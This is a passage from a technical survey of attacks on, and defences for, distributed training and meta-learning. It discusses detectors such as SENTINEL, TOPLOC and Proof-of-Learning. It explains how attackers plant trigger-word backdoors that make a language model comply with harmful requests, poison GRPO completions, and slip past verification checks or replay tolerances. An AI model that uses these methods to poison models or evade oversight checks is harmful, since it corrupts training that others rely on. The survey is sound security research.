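- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both lists onto random directions and measures how far apart the results lie

The verifier flags a worker if even one distance is abnormal. Each measure misses some attacks. The usual metric for such a detector is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accusations that are correct) with recall (the share of attackers caught). Against a mixture of attacks, the best single measure scored 79%, and all four together scored 88%.

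The limits come from the distances that the verifier recorded over the last 100 steps. It sorts them and finds the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, q₁, q₂ and q₃. It flags a worker when

|distance − q₂| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁)

With quartiles of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 and the conventional k of 1.5, the margin is 0.45, so the verifier flags distances of at least 1.45 or at most 0.55. The lower limit can catch a worker who skips the computation and sends something too close to the baseline. SENTINEL adjusts k during the run to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

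After flagging a worker, the verifier alerts the verifiers further down the pipeline. They mark the batch as tainted, don't flag other workers for its anomalies and leave it out of their statistics, which protects the honest operator of stage 5 in the example. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the batch's gradients with the stored average. All machines keep working at their normal pace, so the attacker sees no sign of detection.

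A deviation more than 100 times the limit leads to an immediate ban. A milder one adds a point to the worker's violation counter, and five points lead to a ban. The worker loses a point after 100 clean steps in a row. An attacker who offends mildly once every hundred steps or so could therefore stay in the run indefinitely, although the verifiers would neutralise each batch they flagged.

### What SENTINEL caught and missed

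In the main experiments, 128 workers, eight at each of 16 stages, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters. At each stage open to attack, two of the eight workers were dishonest. Against nine of the twelve activation attacks, SENTINEL banned every attacker, typically within seven steps, and banned no honest workers. In all twelve cases, the final loss was within about 0.02 of the loss without an attack.

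The results for gradients were less consistent. SENTINEL failed to detect any of the attackers who flipped the signs of some or all gradient entries. In those four tests, the loss ended 0.07 to 0.17 higher than without an attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues regard this damage as limited. They prove that, with a fixed limit, the model still reaches a neighbourhood of a good solution despite undetected attackers, and that the size of this neighbourhood is proportional to the limit. Still, a rise of 0.17 means that the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average, which anyone paying for a large run would want to avoid.

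The paper claims F1 scores above 90% in its introduction and above 85% in its conclusion, but some of the harder tests gave lower scores. When three in eight workers were dishonest and used a mixture of attacks, the scores were 87% to 90%. In the largest test, with 176 workers and a 4-billion-parameter model, 95% of the accusations were correct, but nearly a third of the attackers went undetected, which gives an F1 score of 80%. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than in the unattacked run. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught none of the workers who added noise to their activations. It caught all of those who re-sent old activations, but five of every eight workers it accused were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues did little tuning for that model, so more tuning might improve these results.

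SENTINEL also assumes that the verifiers are trustworthy and that honest machines hold the first and last stages, which handle the training text and compute the loss. Only honest workers may take part in the warm-up, because the verifiers learn what normal messages look like during this period, which lasted 1,000 steps in the tests. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an honest warm-up is realistic, since operators often stabilise a run on their own machines before they admit the public.

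Dishonest workers must also be a minority at every stage, which is harder to guarantee than a minority overall. If 32 of 128 workers are dishonest and the operator randomly assigns everyone to 16 stages of eight, there is more than an 80% chance that at least one stage will have no honest majority. The paper includes a formula for how many dishonest workers random assignment can tolerate. At 95% confidence, the formula gives zero for 16 stages of eight workers and 528 out of 1,600, or about a third, for 16 stages of 100. The experiments avoided the problem by fixing the number of attackers at each stage.

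### A backdoor from a single stage

SENTINEL was designed mainly to stop attackers who want to wreck a run, and its paper lists backdoors among the remaining threats. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* reports that an attacker who controls one middle stage can plant a backdoor, even though they see only activations and gradients, not prompts or answers. Before the run, the attacker trains an altered version of the stage that makes the whole model comply with harmful requests when a trigger word is present. During the shared run, they gradually blend the alteration into the real stage.

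In the experiment, the attacker held one of four stages of a 1-billion-parameter model while the group fine-tuned it on financial questions. The attacker's backdoor reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests containing the trigger from 80% to 6%. The loss on held-out text hardly changed, so someone watching the usual training curves would not have noticed the attack. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of the harmful requests.

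The percentages come from one small model and one position in the pipeline, so they may not hold for other runs. The attacker also has to know the base model and which layers the stage will contain. In an open run the base model is normally public, and an attacker who doesn't know the layers could prepare a version for each possible stage.

The paper tests no defence except the safety training and leaves other countermeasures to future work. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL against attackers who knew how it worked and drifted slowly away from the moving average, and it detected them all. But those attackers were trying to ruin the model, which takes large changes, whereas a backdoor probably changes the activations on ordinary text very little. Each stage in the backdoor experiment was also held by a single machine, so SENTINEL's baseline for the attacker's stage would have come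 from the attacker's own messages.

Comparing parameters might work better where several machines hold the same stage. Honest copies should match after every update, so a change that an attacker blended into one copy would stand out, unless the attacker could show the operator a clean copy and train with another. An auditor with suitable records could also repeat some of the stage's updates to check them.

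### One score for every token

Reinforcement learning can spread over many machines more easily than other kinds of training, because completions are much smaller than updates. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several completions for the same prompt, and a program scores each one, often with 1 for a correct final answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. GRPO then compares each reward r with the rest of its group:

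Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards, σ is their standard deviation, and Aᵢ is the advantage of completion i. For the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, both μ and σ are 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In its simplest form, the update moves the parameters in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ · (1/|aᵢ|) Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢ,ₜ)

where G is the number of completions in the group, |aᵢ| is the length of completion i in tokens, and π(aᵢ,ₜ) is the probability that the model gave to token t after everything before it. There is one advantage for the whole completion. If it is +1, the update makes every token in that completion more likely, including tokens that had nothing to do with the answer.

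Normally this does little harm. If the model sometimes begins with "Let's see", the phrase appears in both correct and incorrect solutions, and the pushes roughly cancel. An attacker can prevent this by adding a phrase only to correct solutions. The scoring program finds the right answer and awards a 1, so the phrase gets a positive push every time. The same is true of a harmful line that does not affect the final answer.

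Poisoning a fairly small share of the group is enough to influence training. If a share p of the completions is poisoned and scores 1, while the rest score 0, each poisoned completion has an advantage of √((1−p)/p). Their combined pull is p times that, or √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 when half of the group is poisoned and still 0.4 when only a fifth is. The pull weakens as the honest models improve, because their completions also score 1, which reduces the advantage of the poisoned ones.

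In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tried four attacks of this kind on models with 1.5 billion parameters. One of the four participants was dishonest and supplied 25% of the completions. The researchers measured how far the other three participants' models picked up the behaviour over 100 rounds of training, then repeated the attacks with two defences.

| What the attacker taught | Effect on the honest models | Token-probability check | Judge model |
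|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in mathematical solutions | Almost 100% success within about 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| That 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Failed until about round 50, after which the models unlearned it |
| Loading the attacker's software library in programs | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long solutions | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

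The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most of them took longer. Hiding the correct answers from the participants didn't help in the two attacks where Blagoev and colleagues tried it, because the attacker had the model solve each problem several times and used the most common answer.

How participants divide the work affects how large a share the attacker needs. If they all answer the same prompts, poisoned completions compete with honest ones in every group, and the attack failed when the attacker's share was very low. If each participant answers its own prompts, the attacker controls whole groups, and the false-equation attack worked almost as well with fewer dishonest participants.

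In the token-probability check, each participant runs incoming completions through its own copy of the model and rejects any completion containing a token that was not among the 50 most likely at that point. This blocks phrases the model would hardly ever write. But after "2 + 2 =", "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens, so the false equation gets through. The check also requires everyone to hold the same model, so it cannot be used in networks where participants train different models and share only their completions.

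The judge is a separate language model with 14 billion parameters. It reads every completion and sets the reward to zero if it finds anything malicious or irrelevant. In a sample of attackers' completions, it accepted fewer than 4% of those with the added phrase and fewer than 2% of those with the false equation. But it also rejected about a quarter of a set of good, honest solutions. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the honest solutions, but also 37% of the completions with the added phrase. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, and a real attacker might well include text designed to do that.

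Blagoev and colleagues also let the models in training act as their own judges, which would have made a second model unnecessary. The models ended up accepting everything, because training rewarded them for correct solutions but never for correct verdicts.

Both defences missed the attack that made solutions longer. The attacker picked long, correct solutions that the model itself had written and submitted those. A cap on length would limit the damage, but the right cap depends on the task, and a hard problem may need a long solution.

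### TOPLOC

A coordinator who accepts completions from strangers wants to know at least that they came from the right model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this, developed by Prime Intellect. The check uses the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which a language model computes the probabilities of the next token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 entries.

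1. At every 32nd token, the worker takes the 128 largest entries of the last hidden state and notes their positions.
2. It encodes them in 258 bytes and sends these with the completion.
3. A validator feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model, takes the largest entries at the same points and compares them with the worker's.

The validator finishes much sooner than the worker did, because a model has to generate tokens one after another but can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

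An ordinary hash of the hidden state would not work here, because honest machines round differently. Rounding disturbs small entries more than large ones, so TOPLOC uses only the largest.

The encoding saves space by leaving out the positions. Suppose the two largest entries are a 5 at position 1 and a 9 at position 3. Both points lie on the line y = 2x + 3, so the worker sends only the numbers 2 and 3. A validator whose own largest entries are at positions 1 and 3 recovers 5 and 9 from the formula. If its largest entries are at positions 2 and 6, it gets 7 and 15, which almost certainly don't match its own values there. With 128 points, the worker sends the coefficients of a higher-degree polynomial, and the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed size.

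A computer stores each entry as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The validator rejects the completion if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the remaining entries differ too much. TOPLOC made no errors in the tests. Honest completions had at most 28 mismatched exponents, even when the worker and the validator used different processors or software. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model produced at least 125.

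TOPLOC has more difficulty detecting subtler changes. Ong and colleagues report that the margin was small when the worker used 8-bit precision, and that slight fine-tuning would be significantly harder to detect. Successive reinforcement learning checkpoints differ by similarly slight updates, so TOPLOC may not reliably distinguish the current checkpoint from the previous one.

The proof also does not establish who or what wrote the text. A worker can have a smaller model write the completion, run the declared model over it once and send valid hidden states. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. A worker could do the same with text a person wrote, so TOPLOC alone would not stop the attackers in *Hail to the Thief*.

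### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in a real run. Outside contributors generated the completions used to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in mathematics and programming. Prime Intellect updated the parameters on its own trusted cluster and relied on trusted validators. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster, so most of the work ran on hardware that Prime Intellect did not control.

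The validators made several checks besides TOPLOC:

- **Endings.** A completion had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. Otherwise workers could have saved effort by stopping early.
- **Token probabilities.** When the declared model writes a text, most of the chosen tokens have probabilities near 1. When a smaller model writes it, a second cluster appears near 0.
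- **Choice of problems.** A formula based on the worker's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determined which problems the worker got. The validator could repeat the selection.
- **Reported numbers.** Rewards and advantages had to lie within set limits.

The token-probability check covers the gap TOPLOC leaves, at least for whole completions from a smaller model. The fixed choice of problems would make the false-equation attack harder, because that attack depended on picking suitable questions. The check on rewards is weaker, because workers tested the model's programs on their own machines and one who reported a reward of 1 for a failed program would still be within the limits. Jaghouar and colleagues list no other check on the rewards.

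Generating the proofs slowed the workers by only about 1%. Validators checked a random sample of submissions and usually finished within a minute. A worker whose submission failed was expelled and fined.

If validators check one file in ten, a worker who fakes 20 files has a 12% chance of escaping detection (0.9 to the power of 20). A large enough fine makes this a bad bet for someone who only wants payment. But someone who wants to change the model may be willing to pay the fine, and any poisoned files that got through before the worker was expelled have already influenced the training.

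### Genuine completions can still do harm

A worker can follow all of these rules and still choose what to send. It can run the declared model many times on the assigned problem and submit only the completions that suit its purpose. Each one will have a valid proof and ordinary token probabilities, because the declared model generated it. The attacker who taught models to be long-winded used this method. If an unwanted habit appears in 1% of correct solutions, a worker who generates 1,000 correct solutions can expect ten to show it. GRPO then makes the habit more common, so the worker needs fewer attempts in the next round.

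Small edits might also escape detection. One false line in a solution of several thousand tokens adds only a handful of improbable tokens, which hardly changes the overall pattern of probabilities. Blagoev and colleagues did not run their attacks against TOPLOC or the other checks in INTELLECT-2, so it is unclear how many would have succeeded.

They suggest a remedy for selection and editing but did not build it. If everyone uses the same model, arithmetic that gives identical results on every machine, and a published random seed for each completion, then each prompt and seed can produce only one completion, and a validator could detect any other text. Identical arithmetic is hard to achieve on different processors.

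A more recent system still relies on matching hidden states approximately. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a check called grail Proof, which its developers used while training Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. At every token, it takes the 32 largest entries of the hidden state, rounds them coarsely and condenses them into four bytes. TOPLOC uses about eight bytes per token on average and samples the hidden state only at every 32nd token. Grail Proof also adjusts its tolerances for differences between processors.

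According to the paper, this prevents contributors from using outdated or modified checkpoints. The claim is plausible for a very different model, but a tolerance wide enough for rounding differences could also accept a checkpoint that is one or two small updates old. That may not matter much, since Jaghouar and colleagues found in a smaller experiment that completions up to four steps out of date did not hurt training. Selection is a more serious problem, because a contributor could generate a hundred completions with the current checkpoint, send only the worst one, and still pass grail Proof.

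## How can a system that learns to learn be attacked?

A contributor who selects completions influences what a model learns, and in meta-learning an attacker can also influence how the system learns. Most experiments on these attacks date from 2020 to 2022 and used small image classifiers, so their results are early evidence and may not carry over to large language models.

### How MAML learns a starting point

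Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, one of the best-known methods of meta-learning. MAML looks for starting parameters θ from which a model can learn a new task in one or a few steps. During meta-training, the inner loop adapts the parameters to the support set Sᵢ of each practice task i:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇L(Sᵢ; θ)

Here L is the loss and α is the step size. The system then tests the adapted parameters on other examples from the same task, the query set Qᵢ. The outer loop changes the starting point to reduce the loss on these tests, with a step size β of its own:

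θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σᵢ L(Qᵢ; θ′ᵢ)

The outer gradient measures how the test loss depends on θ, not on θ′ᵢ, so computing it requires differentiating through the inner step.

Suppose the model is a single number θ, each task is a target y that θ should match, and the loss is (θ − y)²/2. The gradient is θ − y, so with α = 0.5 one inner step moves θ halfway to the target. If the meta-training tasks have the targets 1 and 3, the outer loop settles on θ = 2, and one inner step from there reaches 1.5 for the first target and 2.5 for the second. If an attacker adds a third task with the target −10, the outer loop settles on −2 instead. A user whose target is 3 then gets 0.5 after one step rather than 2.5, even though the user's own data are clean.

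More adaptation would soon repair the damage in this tiny model, since five steps remove about 97% of the distance to the target, but backdoors in neural networks last much longer.

### Learned optimizers and amortised meta-learners

MAML learns where to start but still adapts by ordinary gradient descent. A learned optimizer replaces the update rule with a small neural network, whose own parameters φ come from earlier practice runs:

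(θ′, s′) = f_φ(θ, s, d)

For each parameter of the model being trained, this network takes in the current gradient and running averages of past gradients, and outputs the change to that parameter. In the optimizers that *PyLO* (2025) packages for PyTorch, meta-training can also set how quickly the running averages discount older gradients.

Few people use learned optimizers yet. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe an earlier one, VeLO, as the most powerful to date. Its meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI processor), and it failed to generalise to models with more than 600 million parameters. Their own optimizer, also called Celo2, was meta-trained on images of 8 by 8 pixels in only 4.5 hours on a graphics processor. It was competitive with AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimizer, when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

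In an amortised meta-learner, one network takes the whole support set as input and outputs the parameters of a classifier for the new task, with no inner training loop. A simple version, the prototypical network, averages the features of each class's support images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average.

An attacker has four points of entry to these systems:

| What the attacker controls | What the attack affects | Evidence |
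|---|---|---|
| The support set | One adaptation | Experiments on small image models |
| Some meta-training tasks | All later adaptations | Experiments in federated meta-learning, otherwise argument |
| The starting point | Every model that someone adapts from it | Experiments on image models |
| The learned update rule | Every model that someone trains with it | Argument only |

### Why a small support set is fragile

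Support sets often contain only five examples per class, so each example has a lot of influence. In the one-number model again, with θ = 0, α = 0.5 and the loss averaged over the support set, five labels of 1 give θ′ = 0.5. If an attacker changes one label to −4, the labels average 0, so θ′ stays at 0 and the model learns nothing. With 1,000 labels, the same change would move θ′ by only 0.0025.

MAML's design may make this worse. Finn and colleagues wanted initial parameters that small changes could adjust to greatly reduce the loss on a new task, and an attacker may be able to use the same sensitivity to increase that loss.

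Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, tested how much damage an attacker can do with changes that people would not notice. Each support set had 25 images, five from each of five classes. The attacker knew the model completely, left the labels alone and changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. To find the most harmful changes, the attack repeated these steps 100 times:

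1. It adapted the model to the altered support set.
2. It measured the adapted model's loss on the original support images, since the attacker could not see the images that the user would classify later.
3. It traced that loss back through the adaptation to the pixels of the altered images.
4. It moved those pixels slightly in the direction that increased the loss.

The attack also had to choose which images to alter. It tried each one, kept the most damaging, and then looked for the best image to add. On mini-ImageNet, a collection of small colour photographs, the accuracy of MAML fell as follows:

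| Altered images out of 25 | Accuracy with 1 adaptation step | Accuracy with 10 adaptation steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. Random noise of the same size on ten images reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the damage came from the choice of pixels. With ten altered images, MAML did worse than a model that started from random parameters, which means the attack cancelled the whole benefit of meta-learning. Handwritten characters were harder to attack. One altered image reduced accuracy only from 99.0% to 96.2%, even though Xu and colleagues allowed much larger changes to each pixel.

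The attacker could also damage one class by attacking the support images of another. For example, an attack on the support images of dogs could make the adapted model fail to recognise cats. This is not surprising in MAML, where all classes share the same parameters. The indirect attack had hardly any effect on a prototypical network, which computes a separate average for each class.

All of these attacks require the model's parameters. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, also examined attackers who lack them. Their main target was Simple CNAPs, an amortised meta-learner, with support sets of up to 500 images. They designed a set of altered images jointly to mislead the adaptation. For comparison, they inserted ordinary adversarial images into the support set, each designed separately to fool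 a classifier that had already adapted.

When the attacker knew the model, the joint design reduced accuracy far more than ordinary adversarial images did. With a fifth of the support images altered, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 52.2% to 14.8% with the joint design and to 42.8% with the ordinary images. For pictures of aircraft, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 7.2% with the joint design and to 65.3% with the ordinary images.

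The joint design's advantage over ordinary adversarial images disappeared when Oldewage and colleagues tested the images on a model with a different feature extractor, the part that turns an image into numbers for the classifier. For this test they altered half of the support set and let pixels change by up to 30% of their range. They call such changes mostly imperceptible, but 30% seems large for a covert attack. Accuracy on the attacker's own model fell from 54.5% to 3.6%. On the other model it fell from 40.1% to 28.9% with the joint design and to 29.9% with ordinary adversarial images, a difference within the margin of error.

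They tried to fix this in several ways, such as varying the clean images during the design or randomly switching off parts of the attacker's model. Relabeling the attacker's support set with the target model's predictions worked best. It made both attacks stronger, lowering accuracy to 19.2% and 21.4%, but the joint design still had no significant advantage.

Oldewage and colleagues conclude that the joint attack is impractical because an attacker rarely knows the target's internals. This reasoning does not apply to open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Keeping the parameters secret gives only partial protection, since ordinary adversarial images still lower the unknown model's accuracy by about ten percentage points. These studies aimed to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. Liu, Jia and colleagues, who tested existing backdoor attacks on few-shot learning, say such attacks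 remain largely unexplored in that setting.

### Models that adapt while people use them

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. The examples serve as a support set, but the model's parameters don't change. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes earlier attacks that hide a backdoor trigger in such examples. It notes that the practical threat is limited because the attacker has to intervene while the model is in use.

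Test-time training updates a model's parameters on the inputs it receives. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) studies attacks on language models that update themselves during a conversation. The attacker only has to send queries, and the changes persist into later turns. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) considers an attacker who has only a local substitute for the target model. The attacker practises on many simulated tasks, aiming to make altered inputs that also work on the real target.

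The attacker uses meta-learning as a tool in that method, and also in *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), which applies MAML-style training to build backdoors into speech classifiers. Such work gives little evidence about how vulnerable meta-learning itself is.

### A backdoor from one federated update

In federated meta-learning, participants use their private data to train a shared initial model, which each then adapts to their own task. In *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020) tested whether adapting the model to clean data erases a backdoor, as might be expected.

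One of the four participants was an attacker, and the server used three updates per round. The participants trained with Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML that adapts to several tasks and then moves the starting point towards the average of the adapted parameters. In the test with photographs, the attacker added a visual mark to pictures of yawls (a kind of sailing boat), labelled them as arctic foxes and mixed them with normal training data. The attacker took part in only one round and multiplied its update by three so that it would outweigh the others.

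After this single update and ordinary adaptation to clean data, the model classified 55% of new marked yawls as arctic foxes. In a similar test with handwritten characters, the attack succeeded on 77% of new marked images. Accuracy on other tasks stayed above 98% for characters but fell from over 60% to 50% for photographs, a drop that an attentive server operator could have noticed.

The backdoor then faded slowly. After 50 more rounds with only honest participants, it still worked on 50% of the marked characters, and after 100 rounds it worked on 48% of the marked photographs. Running 500 adaptation steps instead of the usual 50 made little difference. The attack was weaker when the user's support set included correctly labelled yawls, but it still succeeded on 32% of the new marked photographs right after the attack and on 25% after 100 honest rounds.

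Comparing a network with the one-number model helps explain why the backdoor lasts. In the one-number model, every clean example pulls the only parameter towards the right value. In a network, clean pictures of other things produce hardly any gradient that would change the response to a marked yawl, so adaptation leaves that response mostly unchanged.

The attacker in these experiments was unusually powerful, supplying a third of the updates in the round and scaling its update to three times the normal size. Some robust averaging methods use clipping, which would shrink such an update, but Chen and colleagues did not test it. The backdoor also matters only to users whose task includes the target class. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could meet this condition in face recognition by collecting online photographs of a user's friend and training the shared model to label certain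 impostors as that friend.

Their defence works on the user's side, so it needs nobody to inspect the updates and is compatible with secure aggregation:

1. The user mixes the shared parameters with random ones, keeping a weight of only 0.3 on the shared ones.
2. The user replaces the model's final decision layer with a matching network, which classifies a new image by how closely its features resemble those of the support images.
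3. The user trains the settings of this comparison on clean data, and then trains the whole model.

When the user's support set had no examples of the backdoor class, this reduced the attack's success to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five classes. Accuracy on new tasks stayed above 96% for characters but fell from about 50% to about 35% for photographs.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the random mixing. On characters, ordinary fine-tuning after the same mixing removed the backdoor about as well in most cases, while a matching network that kept a weight of 0.6 on the shared parameters did not remove it. On photographs, the matching network worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, which left the attack's success rate at 30%. A user who applies this defence therefore gives up much of what the participants learned together.

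### Starting points prepared for adaptation

Many people adapt a downloaded model without joining a federation. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor for image models that activates when the user adapts the model by visual prompt learning, which trains an addition to the input and leaves the model itself unchanged. The attacker prepares the model by solving two nested optimisation problems, much as in MAML, but the outer one aims to make the backdoor work after the user's adaptation. Most of the backdoored models got past six existing defences. The attack assumes that victims have little expertise in machine learning.

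*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) likewise presents a way to train backdoors in ordinary classifiers to withstand later fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' attacker did not train the backdoor to withstand fine-tuning, so their figures may understate how long a backdoor can last.

A poisoned starting point does harm only if the victim chooses it. In *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) suggest how an attacker could influence that choice. Some meta-learners recommend an existing model for a new task, based on records of how models performed on earlier tasks. An attacker could publish a backdoored model that does well on a similar task, then supply false records so that the meta-learner recommends it. Rezaei and Liu did not build this attack and say that its practicality needs further study. They expect that an attacker who only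 tried to slow learning down would fail, because a good meta-learner would try other models.

### Tampering with a learned update rule

No one seems to have published an attack on a learned optimizer. The argument that such an attack is possible relies on experiments that researchers ran for other reasons.

Some of these experiments show that an update rule can give a model a property that its training data would not. *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise* (2019) describes an optimizer that computes gradients only on clean images but was meta-trained to produce models that cope with corrupted ones. The resulting models did cope better. *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* (2020) found something similar for adversarial images. An optimizer meta-trained on them produced more resistant models from normal data, while one meta-trained only on normal images did much worse.

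An attacker could try to reverse the goal and reward an optimizer for producing models that pass ordinary tests but fail when the input changes slightly. Nobody appears to have tried this, but a client who checked every batch of data and every training step would find nothing wrong, because the provider would have applied the agreed rule correctly.

The closest experiment on sabotage is in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), which considers an attacker who can alter the code that computes the loss but cannot change the training data, observe the training run or obtain the finished model. The altered code creates poisoned examples during training and balances the normal task against the backdoor so that accuracy on both stays high. It planted backdoors in ImageNet classifiers, including one that a single pixel triggers.

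A learned optimizer would probably be harder to use in this way. Loss code handles whole images and can add a trigger to them, while the network in Celo2 receives only gradients and similar statistics for each parameter. Training it to plant a specific backdoor in models it has not seen looks difficult, but training it to introduce a general weakness seems more feasible. Celo2 also scales every update to a standard size and lets the user set the step size. This would prevent a tampered version from making enormous updates, but not from moving the parameters in a bad direction.

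Celo2 takes only 4.5 hours to meta-train, which helps both attackers and users. An attacker could produce a tampered version that quickly, but a cautious user could also meta-train their own copy instead of downloading one. Hardly any user could do that with VeLO, which took 4,000 TPU-months.

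## Can a training run be checked by repeating parts of it?

A verifier can check a provider's training run by repeating small parts of it, a method researchers call replay. The provider saves checkpoints during the run, and the verifier picks some stretches, trains from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the provider's. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run on trusted machines, which would double the total and require enough machines that the client would not have needed the provider.

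The verifier has to decide how closely the two results must agree and how much of the run to repeat. A dishonest provider could exploit either decision.

### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scheme that most later ones build on. It was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove having trained it, and to let a company that spreads training over strangers' machines check their work.

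The trainer works as usual but keeps a log. It contains the starting parameters, checkpoints from along the run, and numbers that identify the examples in each batch. The verifier then does the following:

1. It picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Jia and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for choosing them, and note that a random choice also gives confidence if it includes enough pairs.
2. It loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and trains on the logged batches.
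3. It measures the distance between its own parameters and the later checkpoint, and accepts the pair if the distance is within a set tolerance.

If the replay ends at the parameters (1.00, 2.00) and the log has (1.03, 1.96), the distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Results from honest machines differ slightly because of rounding, so the check needs a tolerance. One way to set it is to have several honest machines replay the same stretches and take the largest distance among their results. Forcing all machines to round identically would remove the need for a tolerance, but it takes more computation.

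A thief who steals a finished model has the last checkpoint but no training log. Training from a random start would lead to a different model, because the thief doesn't know the owner's random choices. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the stolen parameters, by undoing gradient descent, takes at least as much work as training.

### Forgeries that fit within the tolerance

A forged log only has to look right to within the tolerance on every stretch that the verifier might replay, so a forger doesn't have to undo gradient descent. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) notes that Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Fang and colleagues (2023) found ways to construct such logs with less computation than honest training requires.

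Suppose, for example, that the tolerance is 0.01 and the thief may declare any step size in the log. The thief picks random starting parameters at a distance of 50 from the stolen model, draws a straight line between the two, and logs 6,000 evenly spaced points on it as checkpoints. Neighbouring points are about 0.008 apart. The thief also declares a step size so small that training hardly moves the parameters. A verifier who replays the training from any checkpoint to the next therefore ends up about 0.008 from the logged result. This is within the tolerance, so the verifier accepts the log even though the thief did no training.

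A client can prevent this forgery by fixing the step size in advance. Dividing the error by the distance that the replay itself covered, as Nguyen and colleagues do, also helps. In the example, the replay covers almost no distance, so an error of 0.008 is very large relative to it.

A provider that does train the model can still use the tolerance to steer it. Suppose rounding alone changes each of a million parameters by 0.00001. The total Euclidean distance is then 0.01, and a cautious verifier might allow twice that. The provider could then add an error of more than 0.01 to a single parameter, over a thousand times the usual rounding error, and still pass.

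Su and colleagues measured how much steering a plain distance check permits. Their attacker added to the normal gradient a small multiple of another gradient, one that pushed the model towards a wrong answer on a chosen input. The multiple was as large as the check allowed. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Steps per replayed stretch | ResNet-152 (image classifier) | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) |
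|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 4% | 5% |
| 400 | 100% | 11% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Longer stretches are riskier because rounding differences build up during the replay, which requires a larger tolerance. The experiment tested only the distance rule, not a full deployment of Proof-of-Learning. The attacker also chose inputs on which the model was already close to changing its answer, though a real attacker might do the same.

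### The odds of catching a cheat

Even a perfect comparison finds nothing in a stretch that nobody replays. Suppose a provider has tampered with a share p of the segments in its record. One random check misses the tampering with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching the provider is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A verifier who makes 300 checks on a record of 10,000 segments has about a 95% chance of catching a provider who forged 100 of them. The chance falls to 26% if the provider forged ten segments, and to 3% if it forged one. The formula allows the verifier to draw the same segment twice. Avoiding repeats improves the odds slightly, but the verifier would still have to replay about 2,600 segments for a 95% chance of catching a provider who forged ten, and 9,500 if the provider forged one.

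These odds are good against skipped work, because a provider who fakes 1% of the segments saves about 1% of the computing cost and goes undetected only one time in twenty. The odds are poor against a brief, targeted change. A provider could train honestly, swap in a backdoored model between two checkpoints, and then resume honest training from that model, leaving only one false segment in the record.

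Such an attack can succeed by tampering with only a few steps. Su and colleagues tested one that left benchmark results almost unchanged. For each chosen input, the provider tampered with only 100 steps of a 10,000-step schedule, and all ten attempts on ResNet-152 succeeded.

As in INTELLECT-2, fines can make up for low odds if the provider only wants money. In OVIG, Su and colleagues' scheme, the provider pays a deposit that it can lose after a failed check. If the chance of catching the provider is q and the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest one is e, the deposit has to be larger than

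(saved cost + (1 − q) · V) / (q − e) − payment

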